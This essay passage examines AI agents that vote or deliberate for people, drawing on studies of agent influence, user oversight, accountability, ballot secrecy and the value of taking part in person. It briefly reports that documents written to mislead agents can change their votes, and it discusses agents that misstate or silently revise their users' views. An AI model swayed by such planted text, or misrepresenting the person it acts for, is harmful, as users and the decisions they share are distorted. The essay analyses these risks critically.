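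Hall built his own version of such an adviser. With suitable instructions, it agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 real proposals. But small changes to the instructions, such as whether they emphasised long-term shareholder value or accountability to other groups, noticeably changed how often it agreed. Whoever writes the instructions for a widely used agent therefore has some influence over every vote it casts. Hall also found that text written to mislead agents can change their votes. If thousands of people rely on the same system, one misleading document could affect all their votes.

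Different systems may also lean the same way. *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, by Estin, Capuano and Fallati of the communications consultancy Kekst CNC, analyses leading language models' recommendations in contested board elections from 2023 to 2025. According to *Proxy Voting* (2026), four models backed the activist investor's candidates in 45% of nearly 50 contests and the company's in 37%. The human advisers ISS and Glass Lewis backed the company's candidates in about 55%. This doesn't prove that the models were wrong, since the human advisers may have their own bias. But if models replaced those advisers, activists would gain influence without persuading any more shareholders.

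### Ways to keep influence more equal

Platforms could limit how much agents say. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a fixed number of turns to use at any time, but they have not tested this. Their results imply that a limit of 20 words per message would cut the advantage of long messages from 3.4 points to about 0.5. But stubborn agents would keep their advantage, and complicated views would be harder to explain. Rotating the speaking order would take almost no effort and would spread the benefit of speaking last among the agents.

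A platform could also run every agent on the same model, which would remove differences in capability, but every agent would then share that model's bias. For discussions, a city could compromise by offering residents several models of similar ability, preferably from different developers, and checking whether users of any one model get their way more often. The Gemini results suggest this could work, because the most and least influential models differed by only 1.3 points. The gap in Project Deal suggests that bargaining would need models more closely matched in ability.

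*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* describes two related proposals: a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It cautions that an easy solution is unlikely. Matching agents by ability may work in a market, where a buyer can choose another seller, but everyone affected by a bus lane has to take part in the same decision. A public agent service would help people who can't afford a good agent, but it would give whoever runs it the kind of power that Hall worries about.

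A platform could stop people from sending several agents by checking identities and allowing each person one. Anthis and colleagues gave everyone a single agent from the start, so their experiments didn't test how well such a rule would work. The rule would stop one person from posing as a hundred, but an organisation could still persuade a hundred members to give their agents the same instructions. Identity checks might also exclude people who lack documents or fear being identified. Altman proposes watermarks that mark text as AI-generated, along with independent audits and AI platforms run in the public interest. Watermarks would help in forums meant for humans, but they would be little use where agents write everything, because text from a resident's only agent and from someone else's hundredth would carry the same mark.

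Hall wants AI companies to offer models with a range of political outlooks, so that users can pick one that shares their values. Some people appear to want this kind of choice. Vanguard (2026), a large fund company, reports that more than half a million investors have chosen a policy for voting their share of its funds, over six times as many as before. A voting policy combines positions on many issues, like a party's programme, so an agent could follow its user's views more closely. Demand for such agents may grow. Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, reports that the US markets regulator has told managers of index funds that they may abstain or pass voting decisions to their investors. If funds abstain, the shareholders who still vote gain power, as large token holders do when other members of an online organisation don't vote.

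Choice helps only if people can tell which agent represents them best. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) offered participants two agents, one based on how they described their preferences and the other on choices they had made. When one agent was more accurate, 56% of participants picked it, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but those expectations were often wrong. A platform could help by testing each agent on questions its user has already answered and showing her the results.

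*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) warns that small shareholders who hand all their votes to agents may stop paying attention. Hall recommends treating AI as one adviser among several. He also wants software to warn users when a small change in a proposal's wording would reverse an agent's recommendation. His agent voted as he would have on the original version of a difficult proposal. But after seeing how easily he could mislead it, he decided not to let it vote unsupervised again any time soon.

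## Whether people can correct their agents and hold them to account

Andrew Hall stopped trusting his voting agent because he had tested it himself and knew how he would have voted. The sixth premise of the argument for agents is that ordinary users also can and do catch and correct their agents' mistakes. If so, an agent that misreports its user's views on some questions may still represent her well over time.

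### Permission and prediction

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin discussed two formal features of representation. Authorisation is the process that gives a representative the standing to act for others, such as an election. Accountability is constituents' power to punish a representative who ignores their wishes, usually at the next election, or at least to get a response. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, neither feature provides a standard for judging how well a representative behaves.

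An agent can also represent someone well without being authorized to. Suppose a company builds a digital twin of Nadia from her shopping, messages and reading habits, and the twin predicts her vote correctly every time. She has never heard of it, but the council counts its votes as hers. The results are the same as if she had voted, so the twin would pass an outcome test like the one Jarrett and colleagues proposed, but it has no permission to vote for her. Similarly, a bank that could predict all of Nadia's purchases would have no right to make them with her money. The right to vote also includes deciding whether to take part and whom to trust to vote on her behalf, and the company has made those decisions for her.

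Every vote went the way Nadia wanted, but we know that only because the example stipulates it. The council could confirm the twin's accuracy only by asking her, and she wouldn't know to complain if the twin began to make mistakes. The argument that she has lost nothing is stronger if the council treats the twin's output as a forecast. Pollsters don't need anyone's permission to estimate what absent people think, because an estimate doesn't use up anyone's vote.

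Now suppose Nadia appoints an agent that gets three votes in ten wrong. She knows its record, allows it to vote only in her residents' association, and sees each vote. The agent represents her badly, but it has her permission even when it errs, and she can dismiss it whenever she likes. Low and Duys acknowledge that an agent can know a person's preferences without having her mandate.

Pitkin thought a representative need not consult people about everything, as long as their wishes were "potentially there and potentially relevant", so that they could object. A Habermolt user who switches on scheduled participation gives her agent general permission to join debates she may never hear of. This permission meets Pitkin's condition only if the user can find out what the agent said and change it.

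### How often users correct their agents

Habermolt lets users edit almost everything their agents produce. Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform had ever revised one. They also report that 82% of opinions were never revised, but do not explain how 8 people could have revised the other 18%. If these percentages cover all 2,404 opinions, the 8 users would have revised an average of about 54 each. More likely, agents made many of the changes themselves, since the platform lets them update their earlier opinions during scheduled checks.

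In 12 exchanges, users told their agents what was wrong with an opinion and asked for a rewrite. Nine ended with a saved revision, and in the other three the user gave up. Some users thought the agent had put their view too strongly, and one changed "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". Others wanted the opinion to acknowledge a second position. One couldn't understand the agent's expert prose and asked for something simpler.

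The first two complaints are to be expected on a platform that forbids its agents to hedge or present both sides. Changing those instructions might help more people than improving the page where users make corrections. The rewriting also failed at times. When one user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union, the agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion in favour of world government, and the user gave up. About half the complaints followed an email in which the researchers picked out risky opinions for review, so users would probably have complained less often without prompting.

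Correcting an agent's memory doesn't correct what it has already said. Suppose Nadia's agent wrongly records that she wants to ban phones in schools, and relies on that note in 30 deliberations before she notices. Editing the note fixes what the agent says in the 31st, but she has to find and rewrite its statements in the first 30 herself. Low and colleagues point out that this burden grows with the agent's activity, so the problem is worse for more useful agents. The platform also can't distinguish an edit that corrects the agent's misunderstanding from one that reflects a change in Nadia's views.

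### Why corrections are rare

Users may make few corrections because they are satisfied. In the budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately and said nothing they would not have said themselves, though there were exceptions, including one who felt the agent "was steamrolled". But these participants had just given an interview on the topic, whereas most opinions on Habermolt come from memory.

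Many satisfied Habermolt users must have left their agents' mistakes uncorrected, perhaps because the mistakes were too small to bother with. The average agent has given about fifteen opinions. If each opinion had the same independent chance of being right, that chance would have to be 99.4% for 83 of the 91 users to have nothing to correct. In Park and colleagues' study, people matched even their own earlier survey answers much less often than that. The calculation is rough because some agents have given far more opinions than others.

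Users may also have failed to notice. Psychologists call it "choice blindness" when people don't notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) asked Swedes about divisive issues during a general election campaign. They secretly altered the answers to put each person in the opposite political camp, then asked them to explain their views. Participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers.

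Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) ran a similar experiment in Argentina, reported in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*. Unlike the Swedish team, they found that the alterations did not change how people intended to vote. People were also less confident in the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the change. An agent might therefore ask how sure a user is of each view in its memory and recheck the doubtful ones.

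The failure rate can be even higher for unfamiliar material. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI-written replies, secretly swapped some of the replies, and then asked them to justify their choice. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. They had no stake in the texts, so someone with firm views on a local bus lane would probably do better. But many of an agent's decisions will concern subjects its user has barely thought about.

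Even people who have just written down their own opinion accept an AI's version of it with few changes. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals, then received AI-written versions to edit until they reflected their views. They edited only 23% of these, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 63% of the time. Other people, who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI, rated the writers as 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when AI had helped. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme.

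In a follow-up experiment, Röttger and colleagues warned some writers that AI tends to distort people's views. The warning did not make them edit more often, so the researchers doubt that ignorance explains why writers don't edit more. Writers may accept some distortion in return for clearer prose. But a general warning doesn't show them which sentence overstates their view, so some may have known of the risk and still missed an overstatement in their own text.

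Low and Duys favour another explanation, that people don't check their agents when the outcome changes nothing. Habermolt's conclusions bind nobody, so its users' behaviour is a poor guide to what they would do if an agent were voting on their rent. But people may not check their agents even when the outcome has real consequences. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* reports that only 2% of eligible investors opted in to a Vanguard pilot that let them choose a voting policy for their shares. Those votes counted, but each investor held too few shares to make much difference. A citizen with one vote in a million might likewise see little point in checking her agent.

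A platform could separate these explanations by asking a random group of users for their own views on questions their agents had already answered, then showing them the agents' answers. If a user's view matches her agent's answer, she has little to correct. If they differ and she approves the answer anyway, she probably hasn't noticed the difference. If she notices it and leaves the answer alone, she doesn't think it worth fixing. Asking users only whether they approve of their agents' answers would not distinguish the three explanations.

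### How much a person can check

Suppose Nadia has two hours a month for public decisions and needs 30 minutes to study an issue and vote. She can decide four issues on her own. If an agent handles 200 and she needs two minutes to check each decision, she can check 60. That is 15 times as many as she could decide herself, but she has to trust the agent on the other 140.

Sixty is optimistic. A two-minute check can show whether the agent's vote fits what Nadia already thinks, but not what she would have concluded after studying the issue for half an hour. If one vote in five also needs another eight minutes to correct, she spends an average of 3.6 minutes per vote and gets through only 33.

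Trusting an agent with 140 decisions is not obviously worse than what happens now, since most people trust a member of parliament with every bill and check almost none. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge argues that monitoring and punishing representatives often doesn't work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks it can be more efficient for voters to select someone who already wants the same things they do, then expect that person to explain their decisions and answer questions.

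An agent can explain itself at any hour, and *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* recommends sending each shareholder a notice of every vote with the reasons for it. Mansbridge's approach still depends on people choosing their agent well, but in *Should I State or Should I Show?* people offered two agents were hardly better than chance at identifying the more accurate one. Even if Nadia chooses well, her choice may not last, because the provider can replace the underlying model without changing how the agent looks to her. A fluent explanation might also persuade her to accept a vote she would otherwise have opposed.

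Voters share the work of watching a legislator, but each user has to watch her own agent. If one in a thousand of a US congressman's 700,000 constituents follows his votes, 700 people are examining the same record, along with journalists and rival candidates. When only one user in a thousand checks her agent, nobody checks the other 999 agents.

### Making better use of the time

Agents could save users time by asking only when they are unsure, as Buterin proposed, but current agents ask too little. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that carry out tasks on a user's phone. The average task required 0.89 pieces of information that an agent could get only by asking, but agents asked between 0.08 and 0.35 questions per task, and no agent got more than 44.3% of the information it needed. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the required actions but correctly made only 69.4% of the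 decisions that depended on the user.

Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the option a user normally preferred was unavailable. They seem better at responding to an obvious obstacle than at recognising that they don't know something. A vote has no such obstacle, since "yes" and "no" are always available. Telling an agent to admit ignorance may not be enough. Habermolt already instructs agents to say they have no clear position when their memory gives no clear signal, yet in one deliberation most of the opinions written from memory still opened identically.

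The wording of a question matters too. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026) suggests that an assistant should ask about the user's general preference if it is relying on what most people want, and about the situation if it knows the preference but not how it applies. Ana's agent might ask whether she wants fewer cars on her street or, if it already knows about her deliveries, whether loading bays would solve the problem. Showing her a confidence score instead could make her rely more on a wrong suggestion, as displays of uncertainty sometimes do. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends that a request for approval name the specific action and its key details. Instead of asking "Are you sure?", the agent could say "I am about to vote against the bus lane, although the plan now includes loading bays", which gives Ana something specific to object to.

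Software can also direct users to likely mistakes, as Habermolt's weekly email does. Suppose 20 of the 200 votes by Nadia's agent are wrong. If she checks 60 at random, she will find about 6 of the mistakes. If she instead checks the 60 that the software flags as riskiest, and 12 of those are wrong, she will find twice as many.

Random checks find fewer mistakes but give Nadia a better estimate of how many there are in the votes she hasn't seen. If she finds 6 mistakes in 60 random checks, she can expect about 14 among the other 140 votes, although the number could easily be 8 or 20. She can then decide whether to keep the agent. It would make sense to split the checks, perhaps between 40 votes that the software flags as risky and 20 chosen at random, so that she has some warning if the software is flagging the wrong votes.

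Low and colleagues want to replace Habermolt's single block of notes with a structured memory, whose entries link to the opinions they influenced. When Nadia deletes the note about banning phones, the platform could list the 30 opinions that relied on it. They also suggest asking users whether the agent made a mistake or the user has changed their mind. The platform could offer to correct all 30 opinions if the agent made a mistake, but if Nadia has changed her mind, it might update only those in deliberations that are still open, because the earlier opinions were accurate when the agent gave them. Neither correction would undo a decision that an institution had already carried out.

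An agent's mandate could also expire unless its user renews it. If 2% of Nadia's views change each month, about 6% of her agent's record will be out of date after three months and more than a fifth after a year. Similarly, US securities rules generally prevent a shareholder's proxy from lasting beyond the next annual meeting. But people with little spare time, whom agents are supposed to help, would be the most likely to miss a renewal. When a mandate lapses, the agent should abstain and the organisers should count the user as absent. Her view would still go unheard, but the record would no longer suggest that she had taken part.

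### Who answers for a mistake

When an agent casts a wrong vote, the person, the provider or the body that organised the decision might be responsible. If Nadia tells her agent to oppose a bus lane and later regrets it, the mistake is hers. If the agent records her opposition and votes in favour anyway, the provider should answer for it. If the council running the vote accepts votes from agents that residents never appointed, or gives nobody time to check them, the council is at fault.

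Many mistakes will be less clear-cut. Suppose Nadia says she dislikes traffic, and her agent reasonably but wrongly infers that she supports the lane. The provider could have prevented this most easily, by having the agent ask one more question. Blaming Nadia for not catching it would be unfair if the vote was among the 140 she had no time to check. The law offers limited guidance. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* describes uncertainty about how fiduciary duties (legal obligations to act in another person's interest) apply when AI votes for shareholders.

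Agents are also hard to punish. Voters can remove a politician who wants to stay in office, but an agent has no career to lose, so any penalty has to fall on a company or an official. A provider could compensate Nadia, but only the council can reopen the decision, which also affects people who never used an agent. Another reason for the council to accept responsibility is that it gives an agent's statement influence by choosing to treat it as Nadia's view. This reasoning is analogous to the philosopher Wendy Salkin's argument that an audience can make someone an informal representative simply by treating that person as speaking for a group, even if the person doesn't know it.

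The council could therefore show each resident how her agent voted and allow a week for corrections before the result becomes final. It would have to keep the totals secret during that week, because otherwise residents on the losing side could see how many votes they needed and then claim that their agents had misunderstood them.

### Privacy and the secret ballot

If an agent keeps a good record of its user's opinions, others may want that record. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal political opinions unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. It also gives people rights to see, correct and erase their data. Nadia can consent to a record of her own views, but if she mentions in an interview how her husband votes, the agent may store his opinion without his consent.

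Voting adds a conflict between accountability and secrecy. Legislators usually vote in public so that constituents can judge them, while citizens vote in secret so that nobody can buy their votes or punish them. An agent that casts a citizen's vote has to be accountable to that citizen and also keep the vote secret. Nadia can't correct her agent without a record of what it did, but an employer could demand to see that record, and someone who had paid for her vote could use it to check that she had kept the bargain.

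Hiding a citizen's vote would not fully protect her, because her agent's memory can be used to predict it. If the agent matches her vote nine times in ten, anyone who can question a copy of it can guess her secret ballot with the same accuracy. A structured memory would make the problem worse by linking her opinions to the decisions they influenced. Keeping the memory encrypted on her own device would protect it from a breach at the provider, but not from someone who can make her unlock it.

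Existing election law leaves little room for voting agents. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires secret ballots in elections. Britain and France let a voter appoint a proxy, but the proxy must be a person entitled to vote. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, addresses digital technologies and AI in elections in its *Interpretative declaration of the Code of good practice in electoral matters* (2024). According to *The Venice Commission's Digital Doctrine*, the commission insists on strong safeguards for new voting technologies and calls for the protection of personal data in digital campaigning. Agents fit more easily into consultations, where their opinions are only advisory, and into meetings where people already vote by a show of hands. Even there, someone who obtains the memory of Nadia's agent may learn hundreds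 of her opinions, not just the one a neighbour learns from seeing her raised hand.

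## What people lose when they do not take part themselves

Suppose Nadia's agent attends an online meeting about the bus lane and argues and votes exactly as she would have. When Ana explains that she opposes the lane because her shop depends on morning deliveries, the agent replies as Nadia would have. Nadia does not attend and never learns Ana's reason. According to the seventh premise of the argument for agents, being accurately spoken for secures what matters in taking part, so Nadia has lost nothing important. Many democratic theorists would disagree, because they value participation partly for its effect on the participant.

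### What taking part is supposed to do

Habermas thought discussion should change people's minds through reasons, and Anthis and colleagues quote his phrase for this, the "unforced force of the better argument". Fishkin's Deliberative Polls are based on a similar hope. An agent can put Nadia's reasons to other people and may persuade some of them. But if everyone sends an agent, the reasons reach only software, and a thousand agents can meet without any person reconsidering their views.

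Taking part may also build skill. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that jury service and local office educate citizens by making them weigh interests other than their own. Carole Pateman extended the argument to the workplace in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970), arguing that people learn to participate by participating. Nadia doesn't get this practice when her agent takes part for her. She could also become worse at supervising the agent, since someone who has never argued over a budget will find it hard to tell whether her agent argued well.

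Finally, taking part can express equal standing. When a council has to listen to a tenant in the same room as a developer, it treats her as someone it must answer, whatever it decides. Mill thought people are degraded when others take power over their lives without consulting them. That objection is weaker against an agent Nadia chose and instructed than against a digital twin she has never heard of. Sending someone else is not demeaning in itself; company directors send lawyers. But if the developer met the planning committee in person while the tenants' agents filed opinions that another model summarised, the tenants would have reason to feel second-class, even if the summary were perfect. The council could let everyone choose between attending and sending an agent, but the people with the least spare time would probably still end up with the agent.

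### How much deliberation changes opinions

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization* reports some very large changes in opinion. A representative sample of 175 registered voters gave their views on 65 proposals before and after a weekend in Philadelphia, where they discussed policy in small groups and questioned experts. The last column of the table gives the minimum share of participants who must have changed their answer to produce each result. The true share could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

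| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More visas for low-skilled workers | 25% | 50% | At least 25% |
| Military support for Taiwan if China invades | 35% | 69% | At least 34% |
| Free college tuition | 59% | 47% | At least 12% |

The organisers picked these results as highlights, and their announcement compares participants' answers only with their own earlier ones. People also change their answers without any discussion, so a fair test needs a control group that answers the same survey twice.

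Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, had such groups for two online Deliberative Polls that Stanford ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook. In 2022, 6,342 people in 32 countries discussed safety in virtual worlds, and in 2023, 1,529 people in four countries discussed generative AI. The researchers wanted to know whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom or just moves everybody in parallel. They took every pair of participants and checked whether the one who was more in favour beforehand was still more in favour afterwards, using a measure called Kendall's τ:

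τ = (pairs that kept their order − pairs that swapped) / all pairs

On the typical question in 2022, τ was 0.248 for people who deliberated and 0.296 for the control group. This means about 38% of pairs swapped after deliberation, compared with 35% among people who only answered the survey twice. In 2023 the figures were 34% and 31%. On 97% of questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023, swapping was more common among people who deliberated. The difference was small, though, and most of the swapping would apparently have happened without deliberation.

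In the 2022 poll, opinions became more spread out on 39% of the questions among people who deliberated, compared with 3% in the control group, so deliberation did not simply pull people towards the middle. It also helped people form opinions. The share of "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among those who deliberated and from 9.4% to 7.6% among those who did not.

Goyal and colleagues then searched the transcripts of a third event for the source of the changes. At this event, 617 American students discussed political and economic reforms in 116 groups. A language model rated how far each statement supported the proposal, from 0 for opposition to 2 for support. Where the average rating was one unit higher, the group's opinion moved 1.6 points further towards the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. On average, 28% of a group's members said nothing about a given proposal, but their opinions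 also moved, by about 1.2 points. These students seem to have changed their minds by listening to the discussion, which people don't do when an agent takes part for them.

The link was stronger in groups whose speakers backed up their points, while new ideas made no detectable difference. This fits Habermas's account, but the model scored justification based on examples and anecdotes, and a vivid anecdote can be a poor argument. The researchers also didn't control what anyone said, so some students may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then argued for their new position.

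### Yesterday's view and the view after discussion

An agent that perfectly recorded what the Pennsylvanians thought when they arrived would have misreported what at least a third of them thought about Taiwan by the time they left. Whether that is a failure depends on the kind of fidelity people want. An agent acting as a delegate has done its job, because a user who stayed at home still holds her old view. But if the decision is meant to rest on what people think after hearing the arguments, the agent supplies the wrong opinion, even if its record is accurate.

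In their experiment with open-ended policies, Anthis and colleagues let an agent say that the person it represented might now accept a proposal if the discussion had refuted her reason for a view, but the agent could not claim that she had changed her mind. Nadia's agent could tell the meeting that she supports the bus lane because she expects it to shorten journeys, and that she might reconsider if the council's forecast shows otherwise. This gives the others accurate information about her, but it doesn't settle how the agent should vote.

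To vote on the view Nadia would have reached, the agent has to predict how her view would have changed, and language models have done badly at this so far. Jang and colleagues simulated a South Korean deliberation on nuclear power in which the real panel's support for resuming construction rose by only about 2 points. When the simulated agents read summaries of the arguments, their support fell with five of the six models tested, by as much as 28 points. After the debate, support was at least 10 points lower than the panel's with all six models.

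A prediction that nobody would change their mind would have been only 2 points off the panel's final figure, so an agent in that poll would have done much better to repeat what its user had said. In Pennsylvania, the same prediction would have been 34 points off on support for defending Taiwan. An agent would need to know in advance whether a discussion would change people's minds.

The agents in the Korean test were at a disadvantage because each knew very little about its respondent and took part in a much more limited discussion, without expert presentations or moderators. An agent that had interviewed its user at length might predict better. But the test was also lenient, because it compared only totals, which can stay the same even when many people change sides. Even the fine-tuned digital twins in Chuang and colleagues' study had difficulty predicting which individuals would change.

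### Passing the arguments on

The agent could tell Nadia Ana's argument and ask for her response instead of guessing it. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) provides some evidence that a conversation with a model can do part of what a meeting does. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six language models. About three-quarters discussed policies from a set of 65 proposals that four earlier Deliberative Polls had covered, and the rest talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

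Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the Deliberative Polls, and the researchers found no such pattern among people who had talked about travel. However, the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by an average of 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the conversations left it about the same (+0.03). One possible reason is that a model can supply the other side's arguments but not the experience of meeting someone who believes them. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that similar changes in opinion don't show that the two processes work in the same way.

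Ten minutes per issue is still a lot when there are many decisions. Nadia has two hours a month for public affairs, which is enough for twelve such conversations. She could study only four issues by herself at half an hour each, but her agent handles 200. The agent would have to choose the twelve where a new argument seemed most likely to change her mind, and the Korean results suggest that models predict this poorly.

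People who have deliberated about AI agents seem to want to stay involved in important decisions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum at which 503 people in the United States and India discussed what agents should do. They favoured using agents for low-risk tasks. They were cautious about medical and financial tasks, but open to them with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an action becomes final. The forum did not cover political representation. In that setting, a user's approval would be more meaningful if the agent also reported the best argument against its plan.

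*Agora* describes a tool that uses AI to train people in finding consensus. An AI interviewer first talked to 90 Americans about the minimum wage and about whether companies should favour domestic job applicants. A user then drafts a policy, and a language model predicts how strongly each of the 90 would support it. The user can click on any of them to hear a 60- to 90-second clip from that person's interview that explains the predicted view. After revising the draft, the user sees how predicted support has shifted and can listen again.

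In a randomised trial with 44 students, some used the full tool, which let them hear the interviewees, while others saw only the distribution of predicted support. Students with the full tool said they had become better at seeing other people's perspectives, and the policies they wrote acknowledged more viewpoints. The result is promising, but the students spent only 30 to 45 minutes on the task, and the trial did not test whether they would do better in a real argument. The predictions matched interviewees' own votes 82% of the time on two starting proposals, but the researchers did not ask interviewees about the policies students wrote. Students could therefore have learned partly how to raise the predicted support for a policy without making it more acceptable to the interviewees.

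Like a personal agent, Agora uses an interview and a model's prediction, but a person does the thinking. Its designers present it as a way to prepare for human deliberation or complement it. A platform like Habermolt could borrow the idea by sending Nadia a one-minute recording of Ana's voice, if Ana agreed.

### How people rated sending an agent

The experiment in which 746 Americans helped divide AI safety budgets comes closest to testing the seventh premise. On average, participants were most satisfied when they took part themselves, less satisfied when they sent an agent, and least satisfied when a single AI model wrote the policy alone.

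Agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and taking part, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The table shows how both percentages follow from participants' questionnaires. It gives the differences in standard deviations, which express the size of a difference relative to the usual variation in answers.

| Questionnaire | Agent above single model | Taking part above single model | Share of the gap recovered |
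|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Fairness | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The percentages depend on the choice of starting point. If an agent recovers 68% of the gap, that figure measures progress from a process few people would choose to one they liked better, not the share of the value of democratic participation that the agent delivers.

The difference in fairness between taking part and sending an agent was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.12, so the true difference could be zero or as much as 40% of the 0.30 gap. Only one of the questionnaire's five questions asked whether participants had influenced the outcome. The other four asked whether the process was consistent, unbiased, ethical and based on accurate information, and a process could score well on those without giving anyone a sense of equal standing.

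One finding by Anthis and colleagues counts against the seventh premise. Participants were less satisfied with being represented by an agent than with taking part themselves, and adjusting for how accurate they thought their agents were removed virtually none of this gap. If accuracy were all that mattered, people who felt accurately represented should have been about as satisfied as if they had taken part. Some participants' comments suggest what was missing. One wrote that "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". But others found it hard to keep up when they took part themselves, and may have been glad to let an agent speak for them.

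Participants also divided the budget themselves before and after each process. Their own allocations changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them, a small but statistically significant difference. People may have learned nearly as much by sending an agent, but they were probably following its discussion as it happened, since they rated the process after each round. A user who never hears about her agent's debate can't learn from it. Some of the change must also be inconsistency, since few people would divide 100% among four priorities exactly the same way twice. And a change of opinion doesn't show that anyone became better informed.

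The comparison was also limited because even people who took part talked only to AI agents, so nobody met a neighbour who disagreed with them. The study therefore compares two ways of dealing with AI systems, and both largely lacked the benefits that Mill and Pateman had in mind.

Satisfaction is also a poor guide to fidelity, because people can be content with a policy that neither they nor their agents helped write. In the experiment with open-ended policies, the simulated people found the rule they most wanted in 90% of the policies their own agents had helped write, and in 69% of the policies from groups where they had no agent. Real people may be harder to please than simulated ones.

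### Whether agents would replace meetings

Low and Duys have a good reply to much of this. They want agents for decisions that people would otherwise miss. If Nadia would never have gone to the meeting, she loses no practice and no conversation with Ana when her agent takes part. A member of parliament who debates on her behalf doesn't teach her much either. For the many small decisions that nobody has time for, the seventh premise hardly needs to be true.

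The reply is weaker if cheap agents lead organisers to hold fewer meetings. A council could consult a city's agents overnight, while a citizens' assembly needs a venue, briefings, experts and several days of people's time. If money is short and the agents' results look similar to an assembly's, the assembly is an obvious thing to cut. This prediction could be wrong, since a council might instead use agents to find out which questions divide residents most and hold assemblies on those.

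The harm would depend on which meetings disappeared. A city of a million people that seats 100 in assemblies each year includes one resident in 10,000, so abolishing the assemblies would deprive few people of practice. Residents' associations, union branches and school meetings involve far more people, and members might think of sending an agent to these first. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy has concentrated on random selection and deliberation, and should pay more attention to enduring publics and how AI might reshape them.

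Assemblies also show what people think after real deliberation. Jang and colleagues could find the models' errors only because a human panel had met. A city that replaced its assemblies with agents would lose its best way of checking whether the agents' discussions resembled human ones.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes finding out what the world's people want from AI through fast AI consultation followed by slower human deliberation. Language models would first gather views from huge numbers of users and draft a statement within months. People would then discuss it with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct or replace its recommendations. Local and national citizens' assemblies would follow, ideally alongside referendums, and a global assembly could ratify, amend or supersede the earlier results.

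Landemore would prefer to begin with human deliberation but fears there may not be time. She would not stop at the AI draft, because the users of AI products are not a representative sample of humanity and models tend to compress the diversity of moral views. She also argues that legitimacy depends on justifications that people can relate to and evaluate, so she wants other people to test the reasons a model gives. Her first stage uses models to consult people directly, without personal agents, but her reasons also apply to a policy that agents have negotiated among themselves.

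She also thinks some tasks need a body independent of AI companies. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, written with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, Landemore (2026) argues that a citizens' assembly independent of these companies and of governments could help slow a race that neither side trusts the other to leave. Personal agents would suit that role poorly because most would run on models from the companies whose conduct was in question.

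Landemore's sequence risks letting the quick first draft become the final one. Once a government has a statement that millions of people helped to produce, it may see little reason to pay for an assembly that could overturn it. Landemore calls on governments to provide funding and official standing, and to commit to acting on the results. A council that wants agents to add to human participation could similarly pay for the assembly and set its date before consulting any agents.
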